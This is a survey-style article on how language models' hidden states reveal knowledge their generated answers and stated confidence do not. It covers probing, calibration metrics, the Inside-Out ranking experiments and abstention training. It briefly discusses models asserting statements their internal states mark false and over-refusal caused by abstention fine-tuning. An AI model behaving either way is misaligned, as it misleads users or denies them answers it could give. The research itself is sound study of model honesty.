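# Gaps between what language models know internally and what they say or decline to answer

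## Knowledge, confidence and abstention: the terms and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers to factual questions tend to be as fluent as its right ones. Since 2022, researchers have described two gaps behind many of these errors. First, a model can contain information that identifies the correct answer and still generate a different one. Second, the network's internal activity often indicates how likely an answer is to be right better than the confidence the model expresses in words. Both gaps matter for abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Developers who train a model to abstain have to decide which questions it knows the answers to, and their decision can depend on whether they examine its internal activity or its output.

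Most of the evidence comes from closed-book question answering, in which a model answers short questions from its parameters alone, without search or documents. Much of it also comes from open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, because reading a model's internal activity requires access to its weights.

### One question, four readouts

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both correct, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

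The simplest thing to measure is the generated answer. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A "temperature" setting controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Gemma's usual answer here is "BMW". In 1,000 samples, it occasionally produced "Volvo" but never produced "Volvo Buses".

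Behind the generated answer lie the token probabilities. The probability of generating a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

This number measures how likely a string is, not how likely a claim is to be true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the claim is certain. Long answers also get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by another factor below one. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

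Token probabilities can also test whether a model can check an answer, which is a different ability from producing one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The study recorded the probability of the "True" option and named it P(True).

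Another measure uses the model's hidden states, the vectors of activations it computes at each layer and token position. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from one of these vectors, in this case whether the answer is correct. The scores from Gemma on the Volvo question are as follows.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe on hidden states |
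|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

"BMW" has by far the highest generation probability. P(True) ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group" for the top score. Only the probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones. This is a single example that Gekhman and colleagues selected to illustrate their point. It also shows that a score can rank answers well and still be a poor probability estimate, since the probe's highest score is 0.465 and a yes-or-no cutoff of 0.5 would reject every candidate, including the correct ones.

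The remaining readout is stated confidence, which a model expresses in words or numbers. Lin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 answering 952 − 55 with "897" and adding "61%" or "Medium". Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, and any user can understand it. But the model generates it as text, and nothing about that process guarantees that it will agree with the other readouts. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking for scores on several numerical scales but dropped the method because it performed poorly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

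### Where "internal" begins

Researchers disagree about which of these readouts to call "internal", so compatible findings can easily look contradictory. Gekhman and colleagues count anything computed from output probabilities as external, including P(True), and reserve "internal" for scores that use intermediate computations such as hidden states. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) uses "internal confidence" for token probabilities and contrasts it with the confidence the model states. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) does much the same. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term "intrinsic" uncertainty and tie it to behaviour, calling a model intrinsically confident if it would probably give the same answer when asked again.

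Here, internal confidence always means a probe's estimate, from hidden states, of the model's chance of being correct. Token-level confidence means an estimate of that chance from output probabilities, and P(True) is one variety. A model has "hidden knowledge", in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, if a score computed from its hidden states reveals more knowledge than any score computed from its output probabilities.

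### What a probe can and cannot establish

To train a probe, a researcher first collects questions with reference answers, lets the model respond, and marks each response right or wrong. The researcher then runs question and response through the model and saves the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and token. In Llama 2 7B, for instance, that is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. A linear probe assigns a weight to each number, adds them up with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

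$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Logistic regression adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the correct responses and low for the incorrect ones. The language model stays fixed. The researcher picks the layer using a separate set of examples, then tests the probe on new questions. The choice of token also matters. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the tokens that spell out the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

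If the probe does well, the hidden state contains information from which a simple function can predict correctness, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene by altering the hidden state along the direction the probe found and seeing whether the output changes.

A probe's success is also open to doubt. Researchers used probing to study language long before they applied it to truth, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its methodological weaknesses. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes a common problem in which a large probe may learn the task on its own, so that its score reflects the probe's ability more than the model's representation. Keeping the probe linear limits this risk but does less to address correlated features. For example, a probe for correctness might respond to how hard a question is for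 any model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a classifier that flags wrong answers may be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can encode that "BMW" is doubtful without encoding that "Volvo Buses" is right, so they have the probe rank rival answers to the same question.

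### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that, for example, 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 are correct. It discriminates if correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts *N* answers into *K* bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, *n<sub>b</sub>*:

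$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{K} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so each bin has a weight of one tenth. Others use bins of equal width, and the choice of bins can change the score.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

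$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.0.

Ten answers, six correct and four wrong, form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A score that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since 60% are correct, but all 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Yona and colleagues use this case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. A second score gives 0.8 to five of the answers, four of them correct, and 0.4 to the other five, two of them correct. It is also perfectly calibrated. The correct answer scores higher in 12 of the pairs, the two answers tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Replacing 0.8 with 0.99 and 0.4 with 0.95 leaves the order and the AUROC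 unchanged but raises the ECE from 0 to (0.19 + 0.55)/2, or 0.37.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 or 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Bad calibration is often easy to fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that their model looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that makes a model a helpful assistant, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Poor discrimination can't be fixed this way, because rescaling scores without changing their order doesn't change the AUROC.

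This measure matters most for abstention, where a developer sets a threshold and has the model decline to answer when its score falls below it. With the constant score, the model answers every question or none. With the second score and a threshold of 0.5, it answers five questions and gets four right, but withholds two of its six correct answers. Yona and colleagues estimate this loss at a larger scale. They report that AUROCs for factual question answering in the literature cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss falls below 5% only once the AUROC reaches 0.95. The exact percentages depend on the distribution of confidence they simulated, but the loss shrinks as AUROC rises regardless.

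### What a model should decline

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query and separate the grounds for it. Some questions are beyond any person or model, such as next month's lottery numbers. Others have a perfectly good answer that a particular model lacks. Yona and colleagues offer the US television station on which the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* first aired. (Wen and colleagues also cover refusals on ethical or safety grounds, a separate subject.)

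The distinction matters because every model should say "I don't know" to a question nobody can answer, but only models that lack the relevant fact should say it to the television question. Benchmarks do not always test both. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and scored models on whether their replies to the unanswerable ones expressed uncertainty. A model could do well on such a test by recognising the kind of question that has no answer, even if it had little sense of the gaps in its own knowledge, which are the subject of the research on hidden states and confidence.

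Developers commonly teach abstention by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, targeted dataset. They pair some questions with answers and others with "I don't know", then train the model to make those replies more probable. Wen and colleagues' survey includes one dataset made by replacing a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know". Models know different facts, so the dataset has to fit the model. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) sorts the trained model's responses into correct answers, wrong answers, refusals of questions it doesn't know the answer to, and refusals of questions it does. The last kind is called over-refusal, and Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning increased it. They also report disagreement over whether abstention learned on one subject carries over to others. Both the training and the sorting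 require labeling each question as known or unknown to the model. Developers can base these labels on the model's sampled answers or its internal states.

### Early work on self-knowledge and truth signals, 2022–2024

Lin and colleagues were the first, by their own account, to get a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction problems, training it to state its actual success rate on each type of problem as its confidence. They then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 37.4 for the probability the model assigned to its answer. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, with an error of 15.5 against 10.4. So stated confidence could be informative after training, but it was not generally better than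 token probabilities.

The Anthropic study followed two months later and tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated. P(True) was poorly calibrated when the model saw no worked examples, and improved when the prompt included examples or several of the model's own sampled answers. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". After training on the trivia collection TriviaQA, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task and 0.624 on math word problems. P(IK) is hard to classify among the readouts. It comes from an extra output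 attached to the network, much like a probe, but the training changed the whole model, so the result reflects what a model can learn about itself as much as what it already encoded.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, went looking for truth in hidden states without using any correct answers. They completed each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and searched for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, minimised

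$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out assigning 0.5 to both. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe with access to the labels. When the prompt contained wrongly answered questions, one model's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady. The method's weakness is that other features can satisfy the same consistency conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be the model's knowledge.

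In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, each labelled true or false. They trained a small neural network on a language model's hidden states for five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Asking one of those models directly whether the statements were true, with a few examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy, barely above guessing. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model might produce a statement its own states mark as false because it commits to one token at a time. After writing "Pluto is the smallest", for example, it has few true ways to finish the sentence. But the training statements were all affirmative, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts later criticism that the classifier had learned something that correlates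 with truth only in affirmative statements.

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on answers that models generated freely, which is closer to ordinary use. On TriviaQA with the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe at the answer tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score from token probabilities and 0.74 for P(True). With Llama 3 8B the probe's lead was narrower, 0.83 to 0.79. Probes transferred poorly between dissimilar tasks, where they rarely beat token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

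In their last experiment, the one that later work took up, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved overall, and by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including groups where the model usually answered wrongly but occasionally produced the right answer. They took this as evidence that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate an incorrect one. They compared the probe with greedy decoding, random choice and majority vote, but not with choosing by token probability or P(True), so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain could have come from using the output probabilities.

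## Ranking experiments: hidden states that pick out answers the model does not generate

Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, but they did not check whether choosing by the model's own output probabilities could have worked equally well. Gekhman and colleagues made that comparison the focus of *Inside-Out*. They scored the same candidate answers to each question in several ways and measured how often each method scored a right answer above a wrong one.

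### Knowledge as ranking

The definition starts from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Let *A* be the set of correct answers, meaning all the ways to write the object ("Paris", "the city of Paris"). Let *W* be the set of plausible wrong answers, which are other things of the same type ("London", "NYC"). For a question *q* and a score *S*, the degree of knowledge is the share of right-wrong pairs that the score puts in the right order:

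$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the right answer scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise. K for a fact is the average of this term over all phrasings of the question. K\* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

K always belongs to a model and a score together, so one model can have a high K by its hidden states and a low K by its token probabilities. Hidden knowledge is a difference between the two, averaged over a set of facts:

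$$\overline{K}(\text{internal score}) > \max_{\text{external } S}\, \overline{K}(S) + \Delta$$

The margin Δ rules out chance differences. Gekhman and colleagues applied it by splitting the test questions into 50 groups and requiring a paired t-test to be significant at the 5% level.

The ranking experiments did not grade a single generated answer, because a model's reply can change with the phrasing of the question or the decoding method, and greedy decoding sometimes misses the string with the highest overall probability. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should also accept both "NYC" and "New York City", which a single answer cannot test.

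K resembles AUROC, but researchers usually compute AUROC over the answers to all questions together, so a score can do well by giving low values to every answer to a hard question. K compares only answers to the same question, so difficulty is the same for every candidate. This can change a result considerably. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

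### Questions, candidates and scores

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the open database Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues kept four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label, and a work's author. Questions about these relations have one clear answer that is hard to guess. By contrast, a model has a fair chance of guessing a capital city because there are only about 200, and "Where is X located?" could call for a city or a country. The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The definition calls for many phrasings of every question, but they used one to save computation.

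Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question at temperature 1. Sampling supplies wrong answers that are hard for that model to reject, such as "BMW" for the Volvo bus, whereas randomly chosen companies would have been too easy. More samples would have added little, since the last 200 contributed only 0.003 of the probability mass on Mistral's author questions. The samples did not include the dataset's reference answer in 64% of questions, so the researchers added it to the candidates. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged each candidate against the reference by following a fixed series of steps.

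The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True), which was the probability of the letter "A" (correct) relative to "B" (incorrect). The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and the candidate answer.

### Why the probe learned from questions the model could answer

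The researchers trained the probe on answers to 2,000 separate questions that the model got right with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and sampled at temperature 2 until the model produced a wrong answer to use as the incorrect one.

In some earlier studies, researchers had the model generate answers and labelled each one right or wrong. The right answers then come mostly from questions the model knows the answer to, and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe can score well on such data by detecting whether the model knows anything about the subject, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question, such as "BMW" and "Volvo Buses". Pairing a right and a wrong answer to a question the model knows the answer to prevents the probe from relying on this difference between questions.

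Other studies had used invented falsehoods as the wrong examples. Models usually assign these low probability, so a probe might learn to detect improbable text rather than false text. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work on truthfulness for using unrealistic synthetic datasets, which limits what that work can show about text the model writes itself.

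Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether probes trained in these other ways would have failed. They did remove overlaps between training and test facts. For marriages, no person who was the subject of a training question could be the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the training set barely changed the probe's performance.

### The Volvo question, pair by pair

The question about the Volvo B58 has two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs.

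| Score | Wrong answers below "Volvo" | Wrong answers below "Volvo Buses" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating it | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Length-corrected probability | 2 | 0 | 2/8 |
| P(True) | 2 | 3 | 5/8 |
| Probe on hidden states | 4 | 4 | 8/8 |

Generation probability ranks "Volvo" second, behind "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" last. Correcting for length makes the ranking slightly worse, because "BMW Group" (0.114) moves above "Volvo" (0.110). Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which does not count toward K because K requires a strictly higher score. Only the probe has a K\* of 1.

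The result depends heavily on which candidates are in the list. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have ranked the right answer first. The example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which appears in the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that ranked candidates only by whether they repeat a word from the question would also get 8/8.

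### The size of the gap

Across the whole test, the probe's average K was higher than the best external score's in all twelve combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K\*. The relative gap in K averaged 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. Because these gaps are relative, Gemma's 57% means that the probe's K was about 1.57 times the best external score's, not that more than half of Gemma's knowledge is hidden.

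P(True) was the best external score every time, which explains why Llama's gap is small: its probe had a much larger lead over the two generation probabilities than over P(True). A good deal of what Llama fails to generate is therefore still available from its output when it is shown the answer and asked whether it is correct, so that part does not count as hidden under the definition.

Gekhman and colleagues also used several methods, including generation probability and the probe's score, to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples, and measured how often each method's pick was correct.

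| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

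Choosing answers with the probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 points, a 12% relative gain. Choosing by generation probability alone gains 1.1 points, which suggests that part of the gain in Orgad and colleagues' similar experiment could also have come from information in the output. The comparison omits P(True), the strongest external score, so the probe's advantage over external scores may be smaller than 1.4 points.

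Gemma has the largest gap in K, but the probe raises its accuracy by only one point. K counts every correctly ordered pair, including pairs far down the list, while accuracy depends only on which candidate ranks first, so a large gap in K does not necessarily lead to a large practical benefit.

The 32.0% figure measures how often the probe would have chosen correctly if the model had produced the right candidate. A developer could not achieve this jump, since adding the reference answer requires already knowing it. The last row shows that the models sampled a correct answer to 44.3% of questions, so the probe also missed many right answers that were available. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these answers were lucky guesses.

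### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues then applied a stricter test, requiring that no sample be correct in any wording, that the reference answer have a generation probability below 0.01, and that K\* be 1. This held for 7.2% of questions. The probability condition is loose, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would turn up about ten times in 1,000 samples, so the test is strict mainly because it allows no correct samples.

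Luck probably does not explain most of these cases. The 7.2% are about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. On the marriage questions, the models produced about 315,000 candidates for at most 1,500 questions, or more than 200 per question on average. A random ordering of 200 candidates would put the right one first about once in 200 tries. It would do so more often on questions where the model produced only a few distinct answers, and *Inside-Out* does not break down the 7.2% by number of candidates.

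Grading errors are a bigger worry, because a single wrong label can flip K\* from 0 to 1 or back. A question would be wrongly counted in the 7.2% if the judge rejected a correct sample, since the model would then have generated the answer after all. The researchers checked 540 rejected answers by hand and found no such mistake, but the judge rejected more than 311,000 answers on the marriage questions alone. The check is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean some 1,700 missed answers on those questions, compared with an estimated 3,400 correct ones. The true number is probably much lower, because most rejected answers are plainly wrong, and Gekhman and colleagues expect the judge to miss only a few.

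The judge made the opposite mistake more often, and about 9% of the manufacturer answers it counted as correct were wrong. But wrongly accepting a sample removes its question from the 7.2%, so these errors could only make that figure too low. K is much less sensitive to a single bad label, which is why the researchers made it their main measure. Exact string matching would have been a poor substitute for the judge because it found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers.

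### Whether the comparison is fair to the output

Unlike the external scores, the probe learned from labelled examples. The definition compares the internal score with every possible external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They did not test a small classifier trained on the same labels to combine generation probability, P(True) and answer length, which would also count as external. They argue that a single internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists. It is true that they need not test other internal scores, but a better external score could shrink or close the gap, just as a better probe could widen it. The 40% figure is a result for these four scores and should not be read as a fixed property of the models.

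In the probe's favour, it could not have learned the test facts from its labels, because you can't work out who a particular person married from 2,000 other questions. If the probe ranks that person's spouse first, either the hidden state carries the information or the right answer differs from the wrong ones in some more superficial way.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model, sets of premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid, but the model answered "YES" to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the "YES"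 and "NO" logits achieved 0.887 without any training. This difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was always above the cutoff for answering "YES". Moving only that cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUROC lead over the logits was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for the 8B version.

A misplaced cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which a cutoff doesn't change. *Inside-Out* also included the baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend, since its P(True) compares the logits of two answer tokens, and the probe beat it. Villuri and colleagues tested reasoning from information in the prompt, such as whether a conclusion follows from premises, while *Inside-Out* tested recall of facts stored in the model's parameters, such as who married whom. Villuri and colleagues leave open whether their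 result holds outside synthetic tasks, and the gap did not always close even on those tasks. When the small model had to verify where an ant ended up after two or three moves on a grid, the probe reached 0.704 and the logits 0.587.

Another of their results raises more doubt about the gap reported in *Inside-Out*. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the logits of larger models sometimes ranked the answers almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC as low as 0.03 for Qwen3 4B under one order of the options. *Inside-Out* computes P(True) from the letters "A" and "B", in one order and with one prompt. The letters can't have failed that badly there, because P(True) was the best external score. But P(True) might have ranked the answers better, and the gap might have been smaller, if the prompt had used words or, like Kadavath and colleagues' prompt, included worked examples.

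Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and found that they could identify the bad ones without a probe. Ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for its hidden states. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are much easier to detect from the form of the text than an error such as the wrong name of a spouse.

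Even so, the probe in *Inside-Out* could have learned a similar shortcut from its training set. Every correct example was the model's first choice and matched the Wikidata reference, while every incorrect one was a high-temperature sample, which is more likely to be odd or garbled. The probe may have partly learned to prefer clean, complete names, which would favor the reference answers added at test time. A preference for probable answers would not have the same effect, because the model almost never generates the added answers. *Inside-Out* does not report the obvious control, a classifier that sees only the text of the question and candidate answer.

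A related control is to read the hidden states of a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On factual questions, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own in two of three cases. The models they tested succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs of one model's success also predicted another's. On questions where two models differed, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage of about 5% across all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Hidden states therefore contain some information specific to the model, though not much by this measure. Ashuach and colleagues did not rank rival answers, so the equivalent test of K remains to be done. *Do LLMs Really Know What They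 Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Even a perfect K shows only that a model's hidden states distinguish the right answer once someone has supplied it, which is easier than producing the answer. People can often pick a name from a list when they can't recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that cognitive scientists treat recall and recognition as partly distinct. Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone who reserves "know" for facts a model can retrieve unaided could accept all their measurements and still say that the model doesn't know the answer.

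Models can also fail at steps other than retrieval. In multiple-choice tests, the prompt includes the correct option, so the model only has to retrieve the fact that makes it correct. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The hidden states therefore carried separate signals for the correct answer and the answer the model gave.

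If a model has stored a fact that it fails to produce, some change in procedure should bring the fact out without supplying new information. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning can do this. They tested the same four relations on three larger models that can answer directly or after writing out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer, and the advantage persisted up to 100 samples. The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the four relations still rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Since that sentence contains no facts about anyone's marriage or record label, the extra correct answers had to come from the model's parameters.

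That result makes it more plausible that models leave stored facts unused when they answer directly. But it doesn't confirm the probe's readings. The researchers did not measure K for these models, so the answers that reasoning recovers may not be the ones a probe would have ranked first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also treats hidden knowledge as a problem of recall, which depends on how a question prompts the model.

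All these studies infer what a model has stored from its behavior or a probe's results. *LUMOS* (2026) objects that work on this "expression gap" rarely checks what the model saw in training. The objection applies to *Inside-Out*, which never establishes whether a given marriage or recording contract appeared in the models' training text. Without that check, a probe could rank an answer first because the model learned the fact or merely because the answer fits the question well.

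## Behavioural tests: facts a model stores but cannot recall when asked

Probing requires a model's weights, which the developers of most large commercial models do not share. Researchers can still look for stored facts in these models by varying the prompt. If a model fails a plain question but produces the answer when the prompt resembles the text it probably learned from, the fact may be stored in its parameters but hard to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues built a large test on this idea. They took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers very likely include in training data. This partly answers the objection in *LUMOS* that such studies rarely check what a model was trained on.

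One example is the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't name the band that played its first gig there may never have learned the fact. Or it may be able to say where Oasis first played, but not name the band when given the club. Both cases count as the same error in an accuracy score, but more training data or a larger model might supply a missing fact, while a stored one needs better retrieval.

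### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues define a fact as a statement linking two entities, a subject and an object, in the order the source text mentions them. For example, the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers show it the article's text up to the word "bassist" and ask it to continue. A second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name, because a chat model may continue the passage in some other plausible way. The passages have a median length of 100 words and do not contain the answer.

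Four questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and the other in everyday wording. The other two reverse the question, asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

Each model answers every question eight times at temperature 1, and a grading model marks the responses. If *c* responses are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is

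$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c + i}$$

A model has encoded a fact *f* if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the encoding tests, *E<sub>f</sub>*. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions, *Q<sub>f</sub>*:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Knowing is deliberately defined more strictly than encoding, because reproducing a fact once is good evidence that the model has stored it, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is asked. But the two definitions would produce a gap even if the model did equally well on every test. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴). Real results are not independent, because some facts are harder than others, so this example exaggerates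 the effect. Still, failing to "know" a third of the facts in this sense does not mean answering a third of the questions wrongly.

The grade also leaves out responses that are neither right nor wrong, including "I don't know". A model that gave the right answer once and "I don't know" seven times would get a grade of 1. Such responses were rare (under 5%), probably because the prompts asked only for an answer. The test therefore measures whether models can produce facts, but gives almost no information about when they abstain.

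### WikiProfile and the five profiles

The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tests, the four knowledge questions, and multiple-choice versions of those four. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro built most of it. Starting from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, it picked out entities that a reader could not guess from the preceding text, wrote questions about them, and used Google Search to discard questions with more than one valid answer. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed. The researchers then checked by hand 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 with faulty questions.

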